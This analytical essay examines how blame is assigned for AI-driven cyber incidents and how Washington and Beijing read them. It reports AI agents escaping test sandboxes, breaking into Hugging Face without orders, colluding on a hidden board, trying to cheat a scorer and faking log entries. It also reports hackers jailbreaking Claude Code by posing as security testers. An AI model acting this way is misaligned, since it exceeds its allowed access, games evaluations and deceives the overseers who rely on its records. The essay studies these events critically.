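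The text does not specify to whom a government should substantiate its charge, so a government can claim to have done so by briefing its allies in private. The text sets no standard of proof and creates no body to judge the evidence. It does not require anyone to publish evidence or the accused to open its records. The United States and Britain have both said that international law does not require a state to reveal the evidence behind an attribution.

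Rivals can sometimes agree on conduct without agreeing on who was guilty. Beijing called the 2014 charges against its officers fabricated and withdrew from a joint working group on cyber issues. In September 2015, under threat of American sanctions, President Xi Jinping nevertheless joined President Obama in promising that neither government would steal trade secrets online for commercial gain. American security firms saw fewer such intrusions for a time, but the United States accused China in 2018 of breaking the promise. Xi had formally conceded little, like the states that joined the Chernobyl conventions, because his government had always denied such theft.

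### GTG-1002: what the AI did and what people did

In the earlier cases, people wrote the malware and directed it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign in which an AI model did most of the hands-on work. Anthropic detected it in mid-September 2025 and published the report in November. The company calls the hackers GTG-1002 and says they worked for the Chinese state. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organizations and got into a handful. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

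People chose the targets and built the software that broke each attack into small jobs. To get past Claude's training against causing harm, they pretended to work for a legitimate security firm testing its clients' defences. Claude then mapped networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried out stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to a spy. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, and then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. People also authorized the use of stolen passwords to go deeper into a network and decided what data to take.

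Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In its shorter public summary, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic counts perhaps four to six critical human decisions per attack. Claude made mistakes, such as claiming to have passwords that did not work, so the hackers had to check its results.

The percentage measures effort and is weak evidence of who was in control. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the hardest part was building the software, which people did. He thought the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without AI. Someone who approves every escalation is in charge of an attack even if they do a tenth of the work. James Corera of the Australian Strategic Policy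 Institute made a similar point in The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), saying that hackers could hand large parts of the job to AI but people still directed the key elements.

### The evidence for blaming China

The report describes the attack at length but does not explain how Anthropic identified the hackers as Chinese. Klein gave CyberScoop some reasons. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and its targets fit the goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators worked from nine to six, took weekends off and apparently stopped for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there were other reasons that he could not disclose.

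Rid and Buchanan describe the same kinds of clue, including the office hours, which they consider easy to fake. Outsiders could not examine any of these clues. The British researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, traces such as server addresses or file signatures that other defenders can search for. The best reports usually include them, according to the University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared them privately with firms and research labs that have information-sharing agreements with it.

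Jen Easterly, a former head of the American cybersecurity agency, praised the company for disclosing the campaign but wanted to see prompts, code and failures. Without them, she wrote, nobody could tell which tasks the AI had accelerated. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, questioned the company's motive. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes him telling an alarmed American senator that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules that would favour the companies asking for them.

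These objections concern different claims. Server addresses would help outsiders judge whether the hackers were Chinese, and prompts would help them judge how much the AI did by itself. LeCun's remark is not relevant to either question. Anthropic may well benefit from fear of AI, but it also admitted that spies had used its product to break into government agencies. I think its account of what Claude did deserves more trust than its claim that China was responsible, because it could see Claude's activity directly but had to infer who was giving the orders.

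It is unclear why Chinese spies would use an American model whose owner could watch them. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that she would have expected them to build their own model, and suggested that they wanted the publicity as a message to Washington. They may simply have preferred Claude and hoped to avoid notice. A false flag is possible, though nobody has produced evidence of one.

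China replied the day after publication. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025* (2025) records that Lin said he was not familiar with the specifics, called such accusations groundless and added that China opposes hacking. Global Times' *China refutes US intelligence accusations of hacking* (2024) reports that he had answered an accusation about American telephone companies in similar terms exactly a year earlier. When the United States charged twelve Chinese nationals in March 2025, Lin went further and called the United States the world's largest "empire of hackers", according to Wang (2025), in *China rejects US hacking accusation, calls out hypocrisy*. When a government gives the same answer to every accusation, outsiders can't use that answer to judge whether a particular accusation is true.

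Chinese officials had their own reason to distrust Anthropic, which had barred Chinese-controlled companies from its services earlier that September. Since Anthropic also withheld the evidence, its accusation was unlikely to persuade them, however accurate it was.

### Whether anyone ordered it

By Anthropic's account, GTG-1002 was misuse, because people chose the targets and approved the attacks. But an AI agent can attack a system that nobody told it to attack, as OpenAI's agents did to the company Hugging Face in July 2026. Investigators therefore have to ask whether anyone ordered the attack before they ask who did.

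The usual clues to who is behind a cyberattack are less helpful when an AI agent carries it out. An agent can work through nights and weekends, so the timing of its activity reveals less about its user. Agents built on the same model may write similar code whoever is using them, so a familiar style is better evidence of the model than of the user. Analysts also infer motives from targets, but an agent pursuing a badly specified task may choose targets that make no sense for any government. The best evidence is the record of what people told the agent to do. The developer of a model like Claude may hold much of that record. But anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and then only the person running it may have a record.

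Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), writing for Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, point out in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that deterrence works only if an attacker expects to be caught. They worry that AI could help attackers hide their identity by making weapons hard to trace or spreading disinformation about who used them. They also worry that a powerful AI outside human control would be even harder to deter, since sanctions and threats of retaliation might have no effect on it.

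International law only partly settles who is responsible. Under articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a state is responsible for the acts of its own agencies, even when they exceed their orders, and of private persons who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. A government would probably be responsible if one of its army units lost control of an AI agent. It probably would not be responsible for a private company's agent that acted against everyone's instructions, although it might still have failed in a duty to prevent harm.

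A government that had ordered an attack would have a reason to blame a runaway AI agent. The victim of a real accident might wrongly conclude that it was ordered, as the Saudi investigators did in the invented example. Either claim would be hard to disprove without the logs, and a suspicious rival might not trust logs that the other side supplied.

### The six questions applied to the cyberattacks

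Detection depended on how the attackers behaved. The damage at Sony and from NotPetya was obvious, but American agencies found that Volt Typhoon had been inside some networks for at least five years. Anthropic noticed GTG-1002 because the hackers were using its product.

Victims, governments or technology companies disclosed all five incidents, but usually only in part. Anthropic did not name the organizations that GTG-1002 attacked, and the American government has not published most of the intelligence behind its accusations.

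Malicious human action caused all five, and the accusing governments and companies agree on that. China also attributes Volt Typhoon to human hackers, though it calls them criminals. Investigators had to separate human decisions from a machine's only in the AI case.

Rival states fail to agree on who is responsible. North Korea and Russia still deny responsibility, even though the evidence against them is now strong. Accusers have also begun to make weaker accusations. La Nación's *China hits back at US claims of malicious AI distillation* (2026) reports that in September 2026 American agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". This is a lesser charge than saying the government ordered it, but Beijing also rejected it as unfounded. The two governments still agreed later that month to set up the incident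 channel.

Anthropic took GTG-1002 as a sign that less skilled groups will soon be able to run large attacks, and recommended using more AI for defence. Its critics thought the tools were already familiar. Neither view is an argument for limiting AI development.

In Geneva, the rivals may have come closest to knowing that they agreed. If the *Wall Street Journal*'s sources understood the Chinese remarks correctly, both delegations knew who was in the American networks, and each knew that the other knew. But Beijing kept denying responsibility in public. Both delegations apparently understood that China was making a threat over Taiwan, which gave the Americans more reason to prepare for a conflict than to cooperate.

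## The Hugging Face attack of July 2026: how the cause was established

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. Within about six weeks, Hugging Face, OpenAI and a team of outside investigators had all published accounts, which agreed on who had done it and broadly on why. By comparison, experts needed six years to correct the first explanation of Chernobyl and fifteen to establish what had happened in Sverdlovsk. One of the outside investigators, writing personally on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot".

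### From break-in to admission

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can exploit flaws in real software. To see the models' full abilities, it ran them without some of the safeguards used in its public products and relied on isolated test machines to contain them. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the models got out through an internal server that supplied them with software packages. They then found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. From 11 to 13 July, they used these credentials and weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems to run commands on its servers, collect more credentials and download four private code repositories.

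Hugging Face locked the intruders out on 13 July and disclosed the attack three days later. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents, but the company did not know which model the agents ran on or who controlled them. The company also reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

OpenAI first responded by contacting Hugging Face as a customer, on 17 July, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems. Staff investigated and found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's platform. On 20 July they contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel the credentials. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them, because its own investigation had shown that the attacker had them. It had also found the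 address of OpenAI's package server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned that it was responsible. OpenAI (2026) announced the connection on 21 July.

OpenAI could have known much earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. In May, agents in training had begun leaving notes for one another on the package server, and an internal team saw some of this. On 27 June, an alert led staff to ExploitGym agents that were using the server to exchange messages and as a route into the network, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. In early July, the agents' traffic crashed the server, and responders found that the agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the server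 offline, repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day, agents had reached the internet through a different flaw.

### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, to examine the agents' behaviour. Their findings appeared on the same day as OpenAI's report. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that had found a shared message board, although each was supposed to work alone. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. About 95% ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

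Much of the trouble began with impossible tasks. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. To pass a task, an agent had to obtain a secret string, called a flag, by exploiting a particular flaw. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without exploiting the flaw. But after reading the paper describing ExploitGym, they wrongly concluded that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and disqualify them. The scorer did not read transcripts, so they could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

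Wijk and colleagues therefore think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, hoping to find records of other test runs there. Hugging Face and OpenAI give a simpler motive. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's belief that the agent meant to "steal the test solutions", and OpenAI wrote that its agents had been looking for solutions online. The outside team's account is more convincing because it explains why agents that could already calculate the flags kept going. The outside team could also read the agents' reasoning, whereas Hugging Face could see only their actions. All three accounts still describe an attempt to cheat on a test.

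The same difference in evidence probably explains why accounts disagree about whether the agents recognized that they were doing wrong. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the AI had not known it was hacking, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But in the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found that some agents described the attack as out of bounds and unethical and then joined in, while others refused. Simon (2026), who compares two incidents involving OpenAI's agents in *The Crowd in the Machine*, also notes that some agents declined to take part or challenged the others.

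The reports also differ on whether the agents managed to falsify the records. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, an agent had faked entries to make the command it ran look like a different one. All the fakes they found were small, obvious tests, though they could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it saw had affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Both statements can be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts the investigators received. In any case, the forgeries were too few to cast doubt on the main findings.

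### What GLM-5.2 did

A Chinese model helped with the investigation, but some claims about its role go beyond the evidence. Hugging Face's disclosure describes two separate uses of AI. First, an unnamed language model sorted alerts from the company's security monitors and helped reveal the intrusion. The company then needed to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions. It tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack code. An article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, identifies these models as Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, on its own machines. With its help, staff took hours instead of the usual days to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the intruders had touched and separate real damage from decoys.

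Four days after the disclosure, Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face had used the Chinese model to *detect* the attack. Yacine Jernite, the company's head of machine learning, told CNBC that the company could "contain it very quickly using this model". The newsletter ChinaTalk contrasts this with the view of the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who read both August reports and saw no evidence that open models had provided significant defence in real time.

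Patel's reading fits the record better. GLM-5.2 did useful forensic work, but mostly or entirely after the attack, and the disclosure mentions it only in connection with the log analysis. Jernite may have meant that the list of credentials helped staff decide what to cancel, which is a form of containment. But the attack had largely subsided before Hugging Face shut it down. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, and Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them. GLM-5.2 did not identify the culprit either, since Hugging Face still did not know on 16 July whose agents they were.

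### Why investigators could find the cause

The matching credentials showed whose agents had broken in, but not whether a person had told them to. OpenAI could determine this from its records of each agent's instructions, commands and written reasoning. It had instructed the agents to use only the specified flaw. Because OpenAI was both the developer and the user, it did not have to identify an outside user, as Anthropic did in the GTG-1002 case.

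OpenAI also admitted what had happened within a day of finding out. It may have had little to gain from silence, because Hugging Face already had its server's address. Letting outsiders read the transcripts was a less obvious choice. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on OpenAI's premises, took no payment, spoke to nine researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning. Because OpenAI had selected the transcripts, they checked for gaps by picking 100 messages at random from the board and searching the transcripts for the action that posted each one. They concluded that the agents in the transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

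The outsiders' independence had limits. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, which Fortune (2026) reports covered only the week from 7 to 13 July. The formal period began on 26 June, but nearly all the data came from that week. The team could not run the research model. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, and did remove some context about how it had trained the model. The three outsiders had far too much material to read themselves, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, analyse most of it. They found no case of it lying to them but were not confident they would have noticed.

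Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded the question of how the model had come to behave like this. The only answer so far is OpenAI's own finding that agents in training had sometimes earned rewards for cheating or for breaking into parts of their environment, and had done so more often as training went on. This is plausible, but it comes from the party under investigation, as did the first Soviet account of Chernobyl, which also seemed plausible. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and be able to run the models and analyse the training data. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results.

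### Slower and weaker disclosures

Other incidents of 2026 came to light more slowly or with less evidence. Anthropic made a similar disclosure nine days after OpenAI's, according to the blog onyxdigital. The Turkish news agency Anadolu reported that three of Anthropic's models had broken into three organizations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, and that a malicious software package published by one of the models had run on 15 systems. In September, Reuters reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident. The gap between April and the first disclosure at the end of July could mean that Anthropic was slow to notice the break-ins or slow to disclose them. The timing suggests that OpenAI's admission may have prompted Anthropic to search its own records.

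The Medicare incident, which involved Australia's public health insurance scheme, is closer to an incident between states because the victim was a government. AI agents accessed a Medicare portal in June, but the Australian government did not receive a report of it until September. After three months, a victim may no longer have complete logs and may have to rely on the developer's. Australia is an American ally and has some reason to trust an American company's records, but China would have much less.

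Outsiders can sometimes find out a lot without the developer's help. In May, OpenAI agents with read-only access to the internet found a way to write on a dormant German programming wiki, where they shared answers to their tasks. Simon reports that a group called the Nightingale Collective reconstructed about 17,000 edits made under more than 3,700 names. From these, the group could tell what the agents had done, but not whether they had been in training or under evaluation.

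The evidence is weakest for the one Chinese case. The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* reports in one sentence that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, exploited a loophole in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, during a cybersecurity test. It credits the finding to Frontier Security, an American company. Chinese officials might well discount its claim about a Chinese model. But Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so a Chinese laboratory with the details of the test could repeat it, while nobody outside OpenAI can repeat tests on the model that led the attack on Hugging Face.

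### If governments had been involved

If an American government laboratory had run the same test and its agents had broken into a Chinese ministry, the ministry's security staff might have noticed the intrusion as quickly as Hugging Face did. But they probably would not have published their findings three days later, because that would have told the intruder what they knew.

The exchange of 20 July would have been the hardest step to repeat. The laboratory would have had to tell a rival that it held the ministry's passwords. The ministry would have had to reply that it had already cancelled some of them, which would have revealed how much it had detected. The incident channel could carry such messages, but it seems unlikely that either side would have sent them without permission from very senior officials.

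Without that exchange, the ministry would have been in roughly Hugging Face's position on 16 July. It would have known that a capable automated intruder had been in its network, and it might have found the address of an American government server. Most analysts would have suspected a deliberate attack, or perhaps a false flag. The data the agents took would not have shown whether they were spying. They collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts and staff messaging system, which any spy would want, but they also downloaded files from a cybersecurity benchmark, an odd target for espionage.

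An admission would have been damaging and not very believable. The laboratory would have had to say that it had been measuring how well its AI could hack, with the safeguards off, and that the agents had then attacked the ministry on their own. Officials in Beijing could easily have taken this for a cover story for a failed operation. It would also have confirmed that the laboratory was working on AI with serious offensive abilities. The Soviet military had a similar problem with the leak at Sverdlovsk.

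Outside investigators could not easily have solved this problem. The transcripts describe previously unknown flaws in widely used software, and a government laboratory would almost certainly classify such transcripts. If it let any outsiders read them, it would choose people it trusted, and Beijing would have little reason to trust them too. Even complete logs might not persuade a suspicious government, which could point out that the agents had learned to forge parts of them.

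The prospects are better if only one side is a government. A private developer whose agents broke into a foreign ministry could publish its findings unless its own government stopped it. OpenAI, METR and Redwood released their reports and the Chinese translations on the same day, so Chinese officials could study the conclusions, though not the transcripts behind them. If the developer were a state laboratory and the victim a private company, the victim would probably publish its evidence and the laboratory would say nothing, much as in the earlier cyberattack cases.

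### The first four questions

Hugging Face detected the attack within days. OpenAI took a week longer to identify the cause, and the alert that led it there was about later activity on its own systems, which was not part of the break-in. If the agents had attacked a company with weaker monitoring, the victim might never have noticed, and OpenAI would then have had nothing to match its evidence against.

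Both companies disclosed what had happened, and did so more quickly than in the other cases. OpenAI withheld details of the model's training, and its report omits the name of one of the other companies whose services the agents used.

The agents caused the attack without instruction, and no account suggests that a person directed them. Whether it was a loss of control depends on how readily OpenAI could have stopped them. Staff halted the test within a day of understanding what was happening. By 23 July they believed they had shut down every copy of the model family, but they found one more on 29 July. However, the agents had been reaching the internet since 8 July, and for most of that time nobody knew they needed to be stopped. It seems fair to call this a limited loss of control. People contributed to it by setting impossible tasks and by resuming the tests after agents had taken over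 the package server.

OpenAI has accepted that the agents were its own and that an earlier response was possible. None of the three accounts settles whether OpenAI broke any law or owes Hugging Face compensation. But nobody has proposed another culprit, and no government had to take a rival's word for who was to blame.

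## How Washington and Beijing read the AI incidents of 2026

For the attack on Hugging Face, the last two of the six questions are what governments thought it showed about the future and whether the United States and China knew that they agreed. In late September 2026, about two months after OpenAI admitted what its agents had done, the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up the incident channel. This timing alone does not show that the attack worked as a warning shot, because officials were discussing a channel before it, and some of them worried at least as much about the other country's models as about AI escaping human control.

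### The Geneva talks of 2024

The idea of an emergency channel goes back to a 2023 summit in Woodside, California. The Los Angeles Times reports that President Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting one. Delegations from both countries met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to four people who attended, the Americans arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese delegates dismissed runaway AI as an academic concern and soon turned to export controls, the American limits on selling advanced chips to China.

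Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to restrict a technology as a trap. He also thought they were less interested than Americans in artificial general intelligence, so loss of control seemed abstract to them. CCTV News (2026), part of China's state broadcaster, covers the same meeting in half a sentence, which says that the two sides discussed the technology's risks, global governance and other matters.

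The American account may be right about what the Chinese delegates said but misleading about what Chinese officials believed. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* describes a safety framework that appeared in China that September, under the guidance of the country's cyberspace regulator. Its drafters thought nobody could rule out that future AI would acquire resources on its own, copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control. The Americans had apparently been trying to discuss similar risks four months earlier. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, doubts that Chinese officials were ever as ignorant of these risks as they claimed. Delegates who suspected a trap had good reason to look unworried, whatever regulators at home were drafting, so their calm was poor evidence of what they believed.

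In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue with China, but that they did not seem particularly interested.

### What Mythos changed

Washington and Beijing became interested in reviving the emergency channel in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at breaking into computer systems that the company restricted access to it. Officials told the Los Angeles Times in May that alarm about the model in both capitals had prompted quiet discussions of the idea, shortly before President Trump's visit to Beijing. One senior official compared the proposed channel to those the two countries already had on other sensitive subjects, and said that nobody had decided how formal it would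 be.

Mythos was a demonstration of capability, so nobody had to establish what had caused an accident or who was to blame. This may be why both governments reacted so quickly. But a demonstration can frighten two rivals in different ways, and the reaction among Chinese technologists was partly fear of losing a race. According to Remler, many of them were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair". Leaders of China's top AI laboratories had already complained that they lacked computing power, and some had said they might never catch up with the Americans.

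CNA reports that by September China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, had warned in a government outlet that advanced American models, such as Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure. He wrote that China should strengthen its AI security across the board. A government that sees Mythos as a threat from a rival has a strong reason to improve its defences. It may welcome limits on American models, but it has no obvious reason to accept limits on its own.

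Many people in Washington also still doubted that they should negotiate. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said in May that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI, because they saw AI as a race that only one side could win. In April the White House had accused Chinese groups of copying American models on an industrial scale by training on their outputs, and of removing safety measures in the process.

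In May, two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing that their governments would talk about AI. They also announced "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", which each side explained differently at home. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, called this "a mutually useful ambiguity", with the White House promoting deals and the Chinese government promoting a doctrine. A Fudan University (2026) commentary published ten days after the summit was more hopeful about AI, and credited the meeting with moving the subject into a more pragmatic framework.

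### Three Chinese versions of the attack

Chinese coverage of the attack ranged from careful summaries to boasting. The newsletter ChinaTalk translated several examples. On 29 August, three days after OpenAI and the outside investigators published their findings, the Chinese science ministry's newspaper, Science and Technology Daily, ran a long report based on them. Its reporters wrote that no human had directly told the agents to attack, and asked how anyone could detect such behaviour in time or stop many agents from increasing the danger by cooperating.

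An official Chinese newspaper accepted an American company's explanation almost immediately. Its reporters may have trusted the explanation more readily because it embarrassed the company. They did not discuss what governments should do, and ChinaTalk suspects that threats of this kind were not yet a high priority for Chinese leaders.

Chinese security specialists also treated the attack as a general problem. Zhou Hongyi, a founder of the security company Qihoo 360, was struck by the agents' persistence. A human hacker may give up after several hundred failures, but an agent can fail ten thousand times and still succeed on the next attempt. He wanted hard limits on how long agents run and what they can reach, and he asked people who disclose incidents to separate confirmed facts from speculation. Huang Wenhong, a researcher at an institute under the industry ministry, recommended treating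 every agent as a potential insider threat and using AI to fight AI. A company could adopt any of these measures without an international agreement.

A second version was more patriotic. On the social network Weibo, state-run accounts promoted hashtags such as "OpenAI lost control of its model" and "Hugging Face sought help from a Chinese model". The state news agency Xinhua wrote that GLM-5.2 had "saved the day". *Who's watching the machines?* (2026), in the state magazine Beijing Review, went furthest, claiming that Chinese security technology had "ultimately neutralized" the incident. This is wrong, because Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 mostly or entirely to analyse the attack afterwards, though some American headlines made a similar mistake. ChinaTalk doubts that the government ordered this coverage, because Chinese media know that nationalism attracts readers.

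Much of the Beijing Review article is a reasonable argument that companies should put security before speed and that countries should cooperate. But it lists the attack beside a reported American use of AI in a military strike in Venezuela, treating a test that went wrong and an operation that a government ordered as examples of the same problem. A reader could easily conclude that the problem was American behaviour.

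The third version came from regulators, who drew lessons for China's own companies. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the cyberspace regulator, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that bypass their test environments and attack outside systems. The attack on Hugging Face fits that description closely. In May, before that attack, the regulator and other agencies had named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents and told developers to get better at detecting and stopping improper behaviour. Officials have also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of agents.

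China also had evidence from one of its own models, Kimi K3, which had got around a test sandbox. CNA reports that the sandbox belonged to Britain's AI Security Institute. The incident makes it hard to argue that only American models do such things.

State television mixed these versions. On 5 October, CCTV News broadcast a feature on AI "crossing the line" that covered an OpenAI agent's break-in at an Australian government health portal. CCTV called it the first time an AI had broken into a government system on its own, and said the agent had taken internal files and tried to write to the server. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) summarizes a milder account from OpenAI, which said that one of its models had entered non-public parts of a Medicare statistics service and that there was no evidence it had seen any individual patient's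 records.

In the same feature, CCTV repeated a CNN story about an American patrol that nearly boarded a merchant ship because an intelligence analyst's chatbot had mistaken the ship's cargo for nuclear material. An officer discovered the error just in time. CCTV also broadcast comments by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who said that AI, like nuclear war, is a danger rivals have reason to prevent together, because no country wants AI to take over. Viewers heard both that American AI was misbehaving and that the two countries faced a common danger.

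### "A club whose membership rules have been drafted"

Chinese state media were much less friendly when Americans proposed slowing down. On 12 September, Dario Amodei published his essay on pacing AI development. The next day Global Times, a nationalist tabloid, called Anthropic's proposals a "Cold War playbook" for keeping China out of the most advanced work. On the 14th, China Daily accused Amodei, Altman and Musk of a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. It compared their plan to a club whose rules had been written before anyone announced the guest list. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI.

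Part of this criticism is fair. The three men all run American companies, and a safety regime without China would not be global, as China Daily pointed out. The suspicion resembles the one Sullivan described after Geneva, although this time companies made the proposal.

The word "fearmongering" is harder to reconcile with what Chinese regulators had published. In September 2025 they issued a new version of their safety framework, which raised the possibility that AI could suddenly become far more intelligent and then seek power. An expert commentary on the regulator's website said one of the framework's principles was meant to guard against risks to human survival, a concern similar to the one Anthropic researchers raised when they warned of extinction.

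Brian Tse, who runs the AI safety group Concordia AI in Beijing and Singapore, says that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in how they frame and rank them. Chinese policymakers mostly regard AI as powerful but governable. They rely on standards, security assessments and duties on developers. Unlike Amodei, they have not proposed placing independent monitors inside companies. They showed that they can hold products back in 2023, when Chinese companies delayed their chatbots for months while the regulator finished its rules. So China's government may be willing to slow its own companies when it chooses, but may refuse to do so at Anthropic's request.

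### American readings

American politicians have disagreed more openly. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that AI, which he calls "super intelligence", would be a big topic, but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is". Hindustan Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* reports that he said China held the same position. But at the White House, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. In November, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, reports that he called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements and that "we have to watch it".

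Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has done most of the work on the dialogue and is the clearest source for what the administration fears. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that in September he suggested the talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to terrorists and other non-state groups. In a speech on 10 November, he said the dialogue should also prevent misunderstandings between the two countries, but warned that nobody should have illusions about their differences.

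Ten days later, Bessent told CNBC that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. He and Chen Yixin each described the other country's models as a threat and concluded that his own side should become stronger. Bessent's argument also leads directly to more chip restrictions, the subject the Chinese delegates in Geneva had originally wanted to discuss.

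A few American politicians draw a different conclusion. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, published an essay saying he found it hard to imagine humans keeping control of systems a thousand times smarter than they are. Democratic Representative Yassamin Ansari shared it and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, which she said could not wait until 2027. Her proposal is much closer to what the treaty plans require than anything Trump or Bessent has said.

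But a Democratic gain in influence would not necessarily make an agreement easier, because American politicians who want to restrain their own companies may also want to restrain China. William Yang of the International Crisis Group, quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, expects Democrats to press for stricter controls on advanced chips once the new Congress takes office in January. Chinese officials who already see talk of AI safety as a cover for such controls would then have another reason to think so.

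### What the two governments agreed in September

Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September, and each government published its own list of results. Their descriptions of the AI agreement are similar. The table's Chinese text comes from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), and its American text comes from Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) and Yeni Şafak's *China, US agree on tariff cuts for $30B in goods*.

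| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |
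| The term "super intelligence" | The leaders agreed to use it for applicable technologies | Not on the list of results |

The obvious disagreement is about what to call AI. Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new American term. China's foreign ministry, when asked, said that it attached importance to the American position and respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. This neither confirmed nor denied Trump's claim. The difference is probably harmless, because Trump uses the term for AI in general, but it could matter if one government later argued that an incident had involved ordinary AI and so fell outside the channel.

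More importantly, neither text resolves a problem that Berkowitz points out: it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents was weak, but it at least defined the accidents it covered and listed the information a state had to send. The two governments agreed that they should be able to talk about AI incidents, but they did not publicly agree on what counted as one.

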